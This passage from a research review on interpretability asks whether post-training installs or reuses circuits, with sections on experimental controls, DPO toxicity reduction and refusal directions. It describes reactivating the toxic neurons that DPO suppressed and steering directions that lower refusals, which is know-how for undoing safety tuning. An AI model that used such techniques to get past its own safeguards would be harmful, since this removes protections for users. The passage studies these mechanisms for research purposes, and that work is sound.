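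The studies also differ in how their models were trained. Goat was trained on arithmetic, but Prakash and colleagues tested it on tracking the contents of boxes. *Navigating by Old Maps* and the mathematics study by Wang and colleagues trained models directly on the task whose circuit they measured, which puts much more pressure on that circuit to change. All three studies and the work on wrappers used supervised training, so none of them shows what preference tuning does to a circuit. Zhou's comparison includes preference-tuned models. In the Tulu series, the dependence on tuned earlier layers was 0.46 logits after SFT, 1.73 after DPO and 2.20 in the final model, but this measures how the layers interact and doesn't identify a circuit.

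To show that post-training installed a circuit, researchers need to show that the algorithm is new, since an old algorithm running on new heads has only been relocated. The most direct way to settle the disagreement would be to run the position test from the box task, or an equivalent, on circuits that moved during SFT, to see whether the new components still run the same algorithm.

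## Which controls are needed before a circuit is attributed to training?

Researchers can find a circuit in a tuned model, show that the behaviour depends on it, fail to find it in the starting checkpoint, and still be wrong that training installed it. The starting checkpoint may show the same behaviour on prompts they did not try. The circuit may be general machinery that a search would find for almost any task. Or training may have changed the circuit, but not because of the data or reward they suspect.

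### Did the behaviour change?

In a hypothetical experiment, researchers ask a base model and its tuned version 200 multiple-choice questions, then repeat each question with a hint towards a wrong option. They count how often each model switches from a correct answer to the hinted one. In chat format, the base model answers only 30 questions correctly without the hint and switches on 6 of them. The tuned model answers 150 correctly and switches on 90. The rate seems to rise from 20% to 60%, so the researchers start looking for the circuit that training built.

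But the base model can barely use the chat format. Given the same questions as plain text, it answers 140 correctly and yields on 84 of those (60%). If the tuned model also yields at that rate in plain text, there is no increase and so no new behaviour to explain.

The rates also come from different sets of questions. The 30 that the base model answered correctly in chat format are probably the easiest, and a model is less likely to give up an easy answer. If the tuned model also yields on just 6 of those 30, the two models' rates are equal on the questions where researchers measured both. The whole difference then comes from the other 120 questions, where the tuned model yields on 84 and the base model has no score. Researchers should therefore compare the models on items that both answer correctly. They also need enough of these items, since 6 out of 30 is compatible with a true rate from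 about 10% to 37%.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that the official chat template sharply lowers the mathematics scores of two Qwen2.5 base models. A study that uses the templated score as its baseline for reinforcement learning probably underestimates what the model could do before training, and counts some adjustment to the format as a gain in mathematical ability.

A model may also need examples before it shows what it can do. Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, gave Gemma 2 2B patterns of three arbitrary words in which the last word repeats the first. The model completed 99% of new patterns correctly with ten examples in the prompt, 17% with one, and 1% with none, since a prompt without examples doesn't indicate the rule. Wessel then copied the outputs of 16 attention heads from ten-example prompts into prompts with no examples, and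 accuracy rose to 56%. Copying the outputs of random heads outside the circuit left accuracy below 1%. When the copied outputs came from prompts with a different rule, in which the last word repeats the second, the model tended to follow that rule instead.

No weights changed in this experiment, so a circuit that seems to be missing may only need the right input. Before claiming that training installed a circuit, researchers should try to elicit the behaviour from the starting checkpoint by putting examples in the prompt. As in the toy example, eliciting the behaviour this way doesn't prove that training later used the same mechanism. If the checkpoint is a base model, the behaviour may also come from chatbot conversations in its pretraining data.

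### Is the effect specific to the circuit?

Removing attention heads at random also does some damage, so researchers compare the effect of removing a circuit with that of removing random sets of the same size. Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, studied whether models follow the prompt when it contradicts what they have memorised. Removing the eight heads they had identified weakened an internal signal for following the prompt by 0.638. Removing a random set of eight heads weakened it by 0.141 on average (standard deviation 0.108), and none of the 100 random sets they tested weakened it as much as the identified heads did.

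The comparison needed 100 random sets because a single one can mislead. An attribution method had also picked out some late-layer components, and removing them weakened the signal by 0.174. That would look like a large effect next to a single random set that scored 0.03, since it is about six times as big, but it was not unusual among all 100 sets (p = 0.36).

The random sets should also have the same mix of component types as the circuit, because a whole MLP block does much more than one attention head. In steering experiments, the random directions need to be the same length as the tested one. When researchers swap whole layers, the random layers must not contain other parts of the same circuit. The first layer controls in Gupta and colleagues' study of sycophancy did not meet this condition.

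Even a well-matched random control can be too easy to pass. Yavuz (*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, 2026) selected 12 neurons that affected how Qwen3-0.6B answered questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the correct option by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The effect also held on new questions. By the usual standards, these neurons look like a circuit for recalling capitals.

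Yavuz then replaced the 12 neurons' values with their values from other capital questions, and the answers barely changed. The neurons had nearly the same values whatever the question, typically varying by 0.12 around a size of about 2.5. Zeroing them had removed a constant that the answer depends on, and they showed no sign of carrying information about any particular capital. Neurons like these could pass a random control both before and after training, so a researcher might mistakenly report that training reused a circuit for capitals. Replacing activations with values from other inputs of the same kind helps prevent this mistake.

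Researchers who find no effect need a positive control, which checks that their method can detect the effect when it is there. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found no reliable sign that models copy rare and common words by different computations. To check their method, they trained small transformers to copy an answer from the prompt when given one cue and to use a memorised answer when given another. They confirmed by ablation that six of these models used different components for copying and recall, and their method detected the difference in those models.

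This check matters most for claims that post-training installed a circuit. If the search would miss a circuit known to exist in the starting checkpoint, its failure to find the circuit in question is weak evidence that the circuit was absent before post-training.

### Why unrelated tasks share components

A large overlap between the circuits of two checkpoints is weak evidence of reuse on its own, although researchers often present it as evidence. Li and Subramani (2026) show in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* that circuits for different tasks can also overlap substantially. They extracted circuits for six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and school science questions, from five models. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of components two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. With one common search method, circuits for two different tasks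 had an average index of 0.56.

Removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy on that task only slightly more than removing another task's circuit did. The difference was 0.7 percentage points with one search method and 5.4 points with a second.

The overlap comes mostly from MLP blocks, which many tasks need for general processing. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, and 14 of these were MLP blocks. One of the three shared attention heads mainly attended to the marker at the start of the text, and the other two attended to relevant words regardless of the task. An index of 0.56 between the circuits of a base model and its tuned version would therefore be no higher than the index between circuits for unrelated tasks.

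Finer units reduce this problem, but the resulting circuits vary widely between examples of the same task. When Li and Subramani built circuits from single neurons, removing a task's own circuit did 29.4 points more damage than removing another task's. But only about 4% of the neurons in a typical example's circuit recurred across at least half of the task's examples, so little of the circuit was stable enough to follow through training.

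An unrelated task provides the missing baseline for head overlap between checkpoints. Gupta and Gupta ranked the 336 attention heads of Qwen2.5-1.5B twice, once by their effect when the prompt contradicts the model's memory and once by their effect when the model recalls facts without a conflict. The two top-eight lists shared no heads. Two random sets of eight would share about 0.2 heads on average. On the conflict task, each trained model they searched shared seven or eight of its top eight heads with the starting checkpoint.

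Removing the conflict heads reduced the model's preference for its original answer by 6.76 logits on the conflict task and 0.35 on recall. Removing the recall heads reduced it by 6.79 on recall and 1.90 on the conflict task. The 1.90-logit drop is large enough to show that the tasks are not fully separate, but each set mainly affects its own task. The result also held across training runs, with three more DPO runs using different random seeds each recovering seven of the starting checkpoint's eight heads.

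### Several circuits can explain one behaviour

Suppose a model follows a hint whenever a signal exceeds 1, and three heads, A, B and C, each add 0.6 to that signal. Any two are enough, since 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2. A search for the smallest sufficient circuit might return A and B in the starting checkpoint and B and C in the tuned one. Half the circuit would then look new even if training had changed nothing.

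Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data and assumptions allow only one value for it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether circuits are identifiable. They trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons, to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit, and they found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, they could interpret each of these as a combination of logic gates in 536 ways. When they repeated the experiment with other networks and tasks, no network had exactly one circuit interpretation.

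The ambiguity persisted in larger networks. In a network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers contained 3,209 valid circuits. Training one network on several tasks reduced the number of explanations, up to about four tasks, so it is unclear how the count scales to a language model that has to do thousands of tasks.

Language models show the same problem. Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for copying a word from earlier in the prompt from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They varied only how common the words were. The circuits had different connections, even across repeated searches on words of the same frequency, but the connections found for one frequency also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance.

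Yavuz also found alternatives among small groups of neurons. He patched 12 neurons to change the model's answers to two-step questions, such as naming the villain who opposes a film's main character. In 17 of the 28 cases where this worked, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer alone. Such alternatives seemed more common when the model was less confident, although Yavuz calls this analysis exploratory.

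The researcher's own choices can make circuits differ even more. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, searched GPT-2 small for the circuit that completes sentences like the one about Mary and John, using thousands of combinations of published settings. Among the 7,561 combinations that produced a circuit, the median overlap between two circuits was 4% of edges. The most common conclusion placed the behaviour in early layers, and the next most common placed it in late layers.

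Unlike the circuits Makou and colleagues found, Mahale's did not all do the same job, and their agreement on individual functional tests was barely above chance. Makou and colleagues kept the search method fixed and changed the inputs, while Mahale changed the method. Mahale's result covers only one small model and one task, but it is a strong reason to use identical settings for both checkpoints in any study of training.

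Because circuit searches vary from run to run, researchers should repeat them within each checkpoint before comparing checkpoints. Makou and colleagues suggest keeping only the edges that appear in most searches. Researchers should then test whether each checkpoint's circuit works in the other checkpoint, as Prakash and colleagues did for entity tracking.

Méloux and colleagues point out that an explanation may not need to be unique if the goal is only to predict or control a model. Uniqueness does matter for a claim about what training changed, because a tuned model might contain an old circuit and a new one, each sufficient for the behaviour. Finding the new circuit would not prove that the behaviour depends on it, and training could have built a new circuit even if researchers found only the old one.

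### When an intervention changes which items count

Studies of prompt and memory often calculate a rate like this one:

$$\text{update rate}=\frac{\text{answers that follow the prompt}}{\text{answers that follow the prompt}+\text{answers that follow memory}}$$

The update rate leaves out answers that follow neither the prompt nor the model's memory, and an intervention can change how many of those there are. Suppose a model follows the prompt on 60 of 100 questions, answers from memory on 20, and does neither on 20. Its update rate is 60/80, or 75%. Researchers then subtract a direction that they think makes it follow the prompt. The model now follows the prompt on 42 questions, answers from memory on 14, and rambles on the other 44. The rate is 42/56, still 75%, so the direction seems to have no effect, although the model follows the prompt on 18 fewer questions.

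Gupta and Gupta found this error in their own audit. When they used a fixed set of questions as the denominator, one estimate of how much an intervention suppressed prompt-following quadrupled, from −0.040 to −0.162. The correction also removed a false bump from the curve relating steering strength to its effect.

To fix this, they choose the questions before intervening and keep all of them in the denominator. Each question must be one the model can answer from memory, and they test this without steering because steering could also change which questions qualify.

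They separately report the share of answers that follow neither the prompt nor the model's memory, because prompt-following can fall for more than one reason. When they subtracted their direction from a DPO model, 41% of answers followed neither, compared with 27% when they subtracted a random direction. Part of the drop in prompt-following therefore came from the model giving no clear answer rather than switching to memory.

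Training can also change the denominator of the rate. In the invented experiment, tuning raised the number of eligible chat questions from 30 to 150, so the rate after tuning covers a different set of questions from the rate before.

### Did this ingredient of training cause the change?

Checkpoints saved between training stages show which stage made a change, and those saved within a stage show whether the circuit or the behaviour changed first. A circuit that changes only after the behaviour has changed cannot be the original cause of the behavioural change.

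Knowing which training stage produced a circuit doesn't identify the ingredient responsible, because every stage also exposes the model to particular prompts, formats and answers. Placebo training keeps these and removes only the ingredient thought to matter. Researchers can assign rewards at random in reinforcement learning, or shuffle the labels that mark the better answer in DPO, as in the work on injected concepts.

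*Checking the Checkers* (2026) summarises the best-known case of gains from random rewards, which raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH-500 benchmark by 21.4 percentage points. Correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points, so only 7.7 points depended on rewarding the right answers. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse under random rewards.

Researchers disagree about the reason for the gain. Some of it may come from memorised problems, since the Qwen model could complete 54.6% of the benchmark's problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. The training algorithm may also amplify habits the model already has, or stronger models may suffer less from bad rewards. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports that on LiveMathBench, another benchmark, the model improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random.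 This suggests that the model was learning the answer format.

Memorised benchmarks cannot fully explain why random rewards raise accuracy. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used newly generated arithmetic problems and trained OLMo 2 7B from checkpoints saved at different points before post-training. Random rewards raised accuracy by an average of 26.8 points when training started from a checkpoint early in mid-training, a late phase of pretraining on more selective data. Half of the eight runs produced most of this gain, rising from 13.5% to between 59% and 77.5%. Across the 12 mid-training checkpoints, the average effect ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to the gain of 26.8. A single placebo run could therefore suggest that random rewards help greatly, do little or reduce accuracy.

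Mao and colleagues replaced the arithmetic questions in the prompts with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. Training with random rewards still raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. When they replaced the instruction as well, accuracy never exceeded 23%. The instruction was apparently enough to bring out useful behaviour, which random rewards could then reinforce by chance.

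If real and placebo training give different results, the ingredient that differs between them matters, but it may not have built a new circuit. At the end of OLMo 2's main pretraining phase, correct rewards raised accuracy by 79.5 points and random rewards by only 4.3. The correct rewards may have taught the model a new computation or selected one that it already had but rarely used.

Training on unrelated data as a control rules out more explanations than a placebo does, and it measures how much tuning in general contributes. When Gupta and Gupta used SFT on examples where the prompt contradicts the model's memory, the update rate rose by 0.063 on average. The gain was only 0.044 over matched SFT on examples without such conflicts, so about 30% of the improvement had nothing to do with the conflicts. For sycophancy, Gupta and colleagues found that even generic assistant examples can be enough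 to produce the behaviour in chat format.

### Tracing a harmful behaviour to data in OLMo 2

The best test of suspect data is to change it and train again. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) did this for a behaviour that nobody had planted. The SFT version of OLMo 2 7B always refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor, even when the request included a 50-word limit. The DPO version also refused without the limit, but complied in 95 of 100 attempts with it.

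The same pattern appeared on 120 user prompts that combined a harmful request with an instruction about length, tone or format. Harmful answers rose sharply between the SFT and DPO checkpoints, and more sharply still in the 32B model. The timing of the rise placed the cause in the DPO stage.

To find the preference pairs responsible, they collected 150 prompts that the SFT model refused and the DPO model complied with. They ran the SFT model on both answers to each prompt and subtracted its average activations for the refusal from those for the harmful answer. They averaged these differences to get one vector for the behaviour. For each of the 378,000 preference pairs, they subtracted the activations for the rejected answer from those for the chosen one in the same way, and ranked the pairs by the cosine similarity of this difference to the vector. In the highest-ranked pairs, the chosen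 answer typically complied with a harmful or explicit request and the rejected one refused.

Sun and colleagues used similar differences to predict how OLMo 3's values would change. Goodfire went further by editing the data and repeating DPO from the SFT checkpoint.

| Change to the DPO data | Reduction in harmful answers | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% | Slightly more refusals of harmless requests |
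| Swap the chosen and rejected answers in those pairs | 78% | Slightly more such refusals and a small drop in mathematics |
| Remove pairs with answers from four of the 20 models that wrote the data | 84% | No significant drop in mathematics |

Removing the ranked pairs gives the clearest evidence about the cause. Goodfire also removed equal numbers of random pairs, because training on less data could itself change a model. Swapping the labels had a larger effect, but it also trains the model to refuse, so the extra reduction does not show that the original pairs contributed more to the behaviour. Removing four source models also removes many pairs unrelated to harmful requests. The choice of models depended on the ranking method, since four methods produced four different sets.

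These experiments are strong evidence that particular data caused most of the behaviour, but they do not establish that the data installed a circuit. When the researchers added their vector to the SFT model, the model gave many more harmful answers to requests with a formatting instruction and hardly any more to requests without one. So even before DPO, adding this vector could make the model comply when a request included a formatting instruction. To attribute a circuit to the suspect pairs, researchers would need to find it in the DPO model and show that it is weaker or absent after retraining without those pairs.

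### How much evidence each claim needs

Showing that a component differs after training takes much less evidence than showing that training installed it. A claim that training strengthened or installed a component requires evidence that the model uses it, as well as evidence about the starting checkpoint and the cause of the change.

| Claim | Least evidence | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Differs after training | Both checkpoints read the same tokens in a format both can use, and the difference is larger than between repeated measurements or searches of one checkpoint | Whether the difference affects behaviour |
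| Used after training | In the tuned model, intervening on the component changes the behaviour on a fixed set of items. Many matched random sets and values from similar inputs have less effect, and an unrelated task suffers much less | Whether the component did the same before training |
| Strengthened by training | The component is used after training and already had the same role in the starting checkpoint. Its effect grows on the same items across seeds, and grows more than after placebo or unrelated training | Whether training also added something elsewhere |
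| Installed by training | The tuned model needs the computation. Other formats, in-context examples, patching, steering and repeated searches do not find it in the starting checkpoint, although the same methods pass a positive control. It appears across seeds with the suspect ingredient and not without it | Whether a better search would find it in the starting checkpoint |

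## What does safety tuning change in the cases of toxicity and refusal?

Safety tuning makes a model write less toxic text, which requires no new ability. It also makes the model refuse harmful requests, which a base model might never have done. We might therefore expect tuning to bypass existing circuits in the case of toxicity and install new ones in the case of refusal.

### Finding the toxic neurons

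The bypass explanation comes from Lee and colleagues' DPO experiments on GPT-2 medium and Llama 2 7B. They used the weights of a linear probe as the direction $w$ that separates toxic from harmless comments. In GPT-2, the probe classified 94% of held-out comments correctly. They then compared $w$ with the output vector of every MLP neuron and kept the 128 neurons whose vectors were closest to it in direction.

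Researchers can translate an output vector into words by calculating which tokens' scores it raises. In GPT-2, one layer-19 neuron's vector mostly raises the scores of swear words. A neuron in layer 12 promotes "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant", and one in layer 16 promotes "disgrace", "shameful" and "coward".

Lee and colleagues created the preference data without human raters, using sentences from Wikipedia as prompts. GPT-2 generated the chosen continuation unaided and the rejected one while the probe pushed its activations towards toxicity. They made 24,576 pairs, and training converged after about 6,700 of them. On 1,199 prompts selected for provoking very toxic text, training reduced GPT-2's average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208.

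The study's design favours its explanation because it used the same probe to identify the toxic neurons and to generate the rejected answers. The training data therefore pushed the model away from exactly the direction that defined those neurons. Preference data from human raters might affect the neurons less.

### An offset made of many small changes

DPO hardly changed the weights. Every set of parameters, in both models, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its earlier version, including the trigger and output vectors of the toxic neurons. What changed in GPT-2 was the residual stream that reached those neurons. If $\delta$ is the difference between the tuned and the original stream just before neuron $i$, the neuron's activation after training is

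$$f\big((x+\delta)\cdot k_i\big)=f(x\cdot k_i+\delta\cdot k_i)$$

Suppose $x\cdot k_i$ is 2, so the neuron is strongly active, at about 1.95. If $\delta\cdot k_i$ is −3, the neuron's input falls to −1 and its activation to about −0.16. The output vector is as toxic as before, but almost none of it is added to the residual stream. Lee and colleagues found that, at layer 19, $\delta$ pointed in a consistent direction across prompts and the swear-word neuron was much less active after DPO.

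They traced this offset to the output vectors of neurons in earlier layers. Most of those vectors had changed in the direction opposite to $\delta$, but they still contributed to the offset because GPT-2's activation function gives inactive neurons a small negative value instead of 0. If an inactive neuron has an activation of −0.1 and training changes its output vector by −0.02 along $\delta$, the neuron adds −0.1 × −0.02 = 0.002 in the direction of $\delta$. That is negligible, but a thousand such neurons would add 2, and GPT-2 medium has 98,304 neurons.

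Lee and colleagues suggest that DPO spreads the change so thinly because its objective penalises moving away from the reference model. They contrast this with the more localised wrappers found after fine-tuning on artificial tasks, where no such penalty applied. In an early version of the paper, they also propose testing whether training only the bias terms (the constants added within each layer) could reproduce the offset, if an offset is all DPO has learned.

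Llama 2 behaved differently. Its MLPs multiply two factors to get each neuron's activation:

$$\text{MLP}(x)=\sum_i f(x\cdot k_i)\,(x\cdot u_i)\,v_i$$

where $u_i$ is a second vector of input weights. The first factor acts as a gate, because the neuron contributes little when $f(x\cdot k_i)$ is near 0. After DPO, both factors were smaller for the most toxic neurons. However, the pattern of earlier output vectors that explained the offset in GPT-2 was missing. The neurons' own weights had barely moved, so the cause was probably still upstream, but for Llama 2 we don't know where.

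### Can the toxic neurons be reactivated?

To check that the toxic neurons still worked, Lee and colleagues amplified the triggers of seven of them in the tuned GPT-2. Toxicity rose from 0.208 to 0.458, slightly above its level before DPO, and fluency did not decline. The effect was smaller in Llama 2, where DPO had lowered toxicity from 0.359 to 0.138. Forcing eight gates open raised it to 0.217, reversing 36% of the drop, and amplifying the other factor raised it to 0.244, reversing 48%.

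The test shows that DPO left a usable toxic mechanism in place, but not that DPO works by quieting that mechanism. An amplified neuron may contribute far more than it did before DPO, and a large enough contribution could make a model toxic regardless of what DPO had changed. A more direct test would set the toxic neurons in the original model to their post-DPO activations, change nothing else, and measure how much of the drop in toxicity follows.

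### The correction across four models

Yang, Sondej and colleagues ran this test in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024). Andrew Lee, first author of the original study, also co-wrote this paper, so it is partly a self-correction. They applied DPO to four models using the same preference pairs. In each original model, they then set the 256 neurons best aligned with the toxicity probe to their average activations after DPO. They measured toxicity with a different classifier, so their scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones.

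| Model | Toxicity before DPO | After DPO | Original model with 256 toxic neurons patched | Share of DPO's effect | Original model with four neuron groups patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 24% | 0.139 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3% | 0.278 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2.5% | 0.260 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16% | 0.138 |

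Reduced activation of the toxic neurons explains about a quarter of safety tuning's effect on toxicity in GPT-2, the model on which Lee and colleagues based their account, and almost none of it in Llama 3.1 and Gemma.

To find the rest, Yang and colleagues measured how much every MLP neuron contributes to the toxicity direction. With $a_i$ for the neuron's activation, the contribution is

$$c_i=a_i\,(v_i\cdot w)$$

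with $w$ scaled to length 1. DPO lowered this contribution in 52% to 58% of neurons and raised it in the others, and the small surplus of reductions left the model less toxic overall. They took all the neurons whose contribution fell and divided them into four groups, according to whether the output vector points towards or away from toxicity and whether the activation was positive or negative before DPO.

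The original account covered only neurons that point towards toxicity and have a positive activation. In GPT-2, these are 7% of the neurons whose contribution to toxicity fell. The largest group (51%) points away from toxicity and has negative activations. For example, a neuron with $v_i\cdot w=-0.5$ and an activation of −0.10 contributes +0.05, which makes the text very slightly more toxic. If DPO moves its activation to −0.06, the contribution falls to +0.03. Patching all four groups together reproduced between 85% and 121% of DPO's effect.

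This success is less impressive than it looks, because Yang and colleagues chose the neurons according to what DPO did to them. They selected those whose changes reduced toxicity, which are more than half of all MLP neurons, and left out those whose changes increased it, so it isn't surprising that patching the selected neurons can reduce toxicity more than DPO does. When they patched the neurons they had left out, GPT-2's toxicity rose to 0.853. The patch also sets each neuron's activation, which normally varies with the text, to a fixed average, and the models' continuations of Wikipedia sentences became somewhat less accurate.

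The finding that each group moves "according to its orientation" also follows largely from how the groups are defined. Output vectors hardly change, so a neuron that points towards toxicity can contribute less to it only if its activation falls, and one that points away only if its activation rises. Over all neurons, the correlation between the change in activation and alignment with the probe was 0.004 or less, so DPO doesn't seem to have changed activations according to how toxic the neurons are.

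A better test of the distributed account uses no information from the tuned model. Yang and colleagues changed the activations of 55% of neurons in the original models by 1%, up or down depending on the direction of each neuron's output vector. This lowered toxicity at least as much as DPO in all four models, though the continuations were again somewhat less accurate. Tiny changes spread across many neurons are therefore enough to make a model much less toxic. The experiment doesn't show that DPO works this way, but it makes that plausible.

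The shares in the table also aren't fixed portions of a whole, because neurons evidently interact. In Mistral, patching the 256 toxic neurons lowered toxicity to 0.455, while patching the roughly 70,000 active neurons that point towards toxicity lowered it only to 0.502. A group with a share of 2.5% has little effect by itself, but it may still matter in combination with other neurons.

The evidence still supports the bypass account's claim that DPO leaves the harmful capability in place. In all four models, the output vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.99 with their earlier versions, and the reactivation results still hold. Yang and colleagues also conclude that DPO only thinly masks the capability. However, the account's claim that toxicity falls mainly because a few toxic neurons become less active does not hold. The results also do not suggest that DPO installs a compact new circuit,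 since the change is spread over tens of thousands of existing neurons. A cross-model patch could test a further prediction of the bypass account, that putting the original model's early-layer activations into the tuned model should bring the toxicity back.

### Refusal in base models

Some base models refuse harmful requests before any chat tuning, although refusal looks like a better candidate for installation because ordinary web text seems to contain few polite refusals of such requests. Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B refuse 48% of harmful requests on average, compared with 90% for their chat versions.

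These figures come from 100 harmful requests written as a conversation between a user and an assistant. A base model continues text, and a refusal is a reasonable guess at what an assistant would say next. The refusal rate therefore depends heavily on the framing. The base model Pythia 12B refuses 13% of harmful requests when the prompt contains only the labels "User" and "Assistant". It refuses all of them when the prompt opens by describing a helpful and polite assistant, though many of these refusals are claims that it doesn't know how to help.

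Claims of inability inflate the refusal count because the scoring method counts any response that opens with a phrase such as "I cannot". "I cannot pick a lock because I never learned how" gets the same score as "I cannot help with a burglary because it is wrong".

In Qwen and Gemma, the base and chat models also appear to share some of the refusal mechanism. Adding a direction computed from either model's activations on harmful and harmless requests raises the base models' refusals of harmful requests above 88% and makes them refuse harmless requests too. Opposite interventions reduce their refusals. The later layers of these base models can therefore already turn such a signal into a refusal. This is consistent with tuning having strengthened an existing circuit or changed what triggers it, although a strong added vector might also supply the output of a circuit that the base model lacks.

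LLaMA 1 7B fits this pattern less well. It refuses about half of harmful requests, and adding the directions makes it refuse more. But the interventions that reduce refusal in its chat version, Vicuna, don't reduce it in the base model, and the direction from the base model doesn't reduce refusal in Vicuna. The base model's refusals are short and blunt and often give incompetence as the reason, while Vicuna gives long moral explanations. Chat tuning may have replaced more of the mechanism here, or the base model may have several ways of refusing that a single direction doesn't capture. LLaMA 1 is also a weaker model that sometimes repeats the instruction, which makes any direction harder to measure.

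### When pretraining data contains chatbots

LLaMA 1's web data also predates the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, whereas Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 came later. By then the web contained many chatbot transcripts, including refusals, and a model could learn to refuse from them during pretraining.

Some developers also add such material deliberately. Qwen2's developers report that they used earlier Qwen models to write part of its pretraining data and included instruction-following examples. They published less about Qwen 1.5, but it may have had similar data. Google filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's pretraining data, which could also make harmful completions less likely than refusals. None of these base models had been post-trained, but their pretraining may have included some of what post-training normally supplies.

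If Gemma's base model already has a working refusal mechanism, chat tuning reused it. But the base model might have learned that mechanism from other chatbots' outputs in its pretraining data, so the result would not show that refusal emerges from ordinary human writing. Results from LLaMA 1 and Pythia suggest that human writing is enough for some refusals, perhaps because people online often say that they can't help with something. To find out how much chatbot text contributes, researchers would have to pretrain two copies of a model, one with chatbot text and one without, and give both the same safety tuning.

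### Truthfulness transfers and refusal mostly doesn't

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares base models with tuned versions on refusal, with truthfulness as a second case. Its conclusion about refusal seems to contradict the evidence for shared machinery.

The truthfulness direction is a model's average activation on true statements minus its average on false ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, this direction was very similar before and after tuning. On statements about which country a city is in, a classifier built from the base model's direction classified the instruction-tuned model's activations correctly 95.9% of the time, against 94.7% for a classifier built from the tuned model itself. Across six sets of statements, the base classifier was never more than 2.3 percentage points worse. Steering with the base direction also flipped the tuned model's answers between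 "TRUE" and "FALSE" about as well as steering with the tuned model's own direction.

By contrast, the refusal directions of the base and tuned models had very low cosine similarity. Du and colleagues then added each direction to a model to see whether it would refuse harmless requests. The table gives the share of these requests that the model refused.

| Model receiving the direction | No intervention | Its own direction | The base model's direction |
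|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 1% | 59% | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SFT (Tulu-3) | 1% | 100% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 0% | 100% | 8% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B, chat | 3% | 68% | 27% |
| Gemma 2 9B, instruction-tuned | 2% | 75% | 9% |

They conclude that post-training changes the refusal direction. The tuned model's direction transfers to the base model, as earlier work had found, but the base model's direction transfers poorly to the tuned model. The asymmetry was reversed for factual knowledge, where patching the base model's activations into the tuned model almost always worked, but patching the other way often failed.

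The contrast with truthfulness is weaker evidence for a new refusal mechanism than it appears, because Du and colleagues extracted the two kinds of direction differently. The truthfulness directions came from the same statements, at the same layer and the last token. The refusal directions came from requests in different formats. Llama's base model got a plain "User" and "Assistant" layout, while the tuned versions got the official chat templates. In Llama, Du and colleagues also took each refusal direction from whichever token worked best, which was the fourth from the end in the base model, the second from the end in the SFT model and the last in the instruction-tuned model. Two tokens in the same model can carry different information, so some of the low similarity may not come from training.

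Llama's base direction is also a poor measure of refusal in the base model itself. The base model refused 21% of harmful requests, and using the direction to lower that rate had little effect. When a model rarely refuses, the difference between its activations on harmful and harmless requests probably reflects the requests' subject matter more than any decision to refuse. Because the direction hardly controls refusal in the base model, we can't learn much from its failure in another model.

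The length of the vectors may matter too. Du and colleagues added each direction at its original length. If harmful and harmless requests are closer together in the base model's activations, the base direction is shorter and adding it has a weaker effect, even if it points the right way. This could explain the result for Qwen, where the base direction was much worse than the chat model's at causing refusals but nearly as good at reducing them. Reducing refusals depends only on which way the vector points. Length can't explain the result for Gemma, where the base direction worked poorly in both tests. Both Gemma directions also came from the same layer and token position, so Gemma is the best evidence in the study that tuning changed something about refusal.

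The SFT row of the table is an exception to this conclusion. The base direction made the SFT model refuse 85% of harmless requests, a higher share than in the base model. Du and colleagues suggest that SFT made the model prone to refusing and that DPO later reduced this tendency in the instruction-tuned model. But different developers trained the two tuned models separately from the same base, so the difference between them can't be attributed to DPO.

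They also found that the SFT model's refusal direction made the instruction-tuned model refuse 98% of harmless requests. The two models' refusal directions are nearly interchangeable, even though different teams tuned the models on different data. Most likely, both kinds of tuning drew on something in the shared base model, although similar training examples might also have led to similar new solutions.

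### Different directions, similar effects

Even a reliable measurement of low similarity wouldn't prove that two mechanisms are separate. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed refusal directions within a single tuned model for 11 kinds of prompt, including requests for help with crimes, questions missing essential information, and requests that assume the model has a body. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarities between the directions were typically between 0.4 and 0.6, and several pairs were nearly perpendicular.

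Yet adding any of the 11 directions had much the same effect on how often the model refused. Stronger steering made it refuse more harmful requests, but also more harmless ones. The choice of direction mainly affected how the model refused, for instance whether it cited a policy or asked for missing details. Using sparse autoencoders, Joad and colleagues found a core of latents that many kinds of refusal share, plus others specific to a style or subject. If tuning changed only the style of refusal, the refusal direction could rotate a long way while the core stayed the same. The contrast between LLaMA 1's blunt answers and Vicuna's moral explanations might partly be a difference in style.

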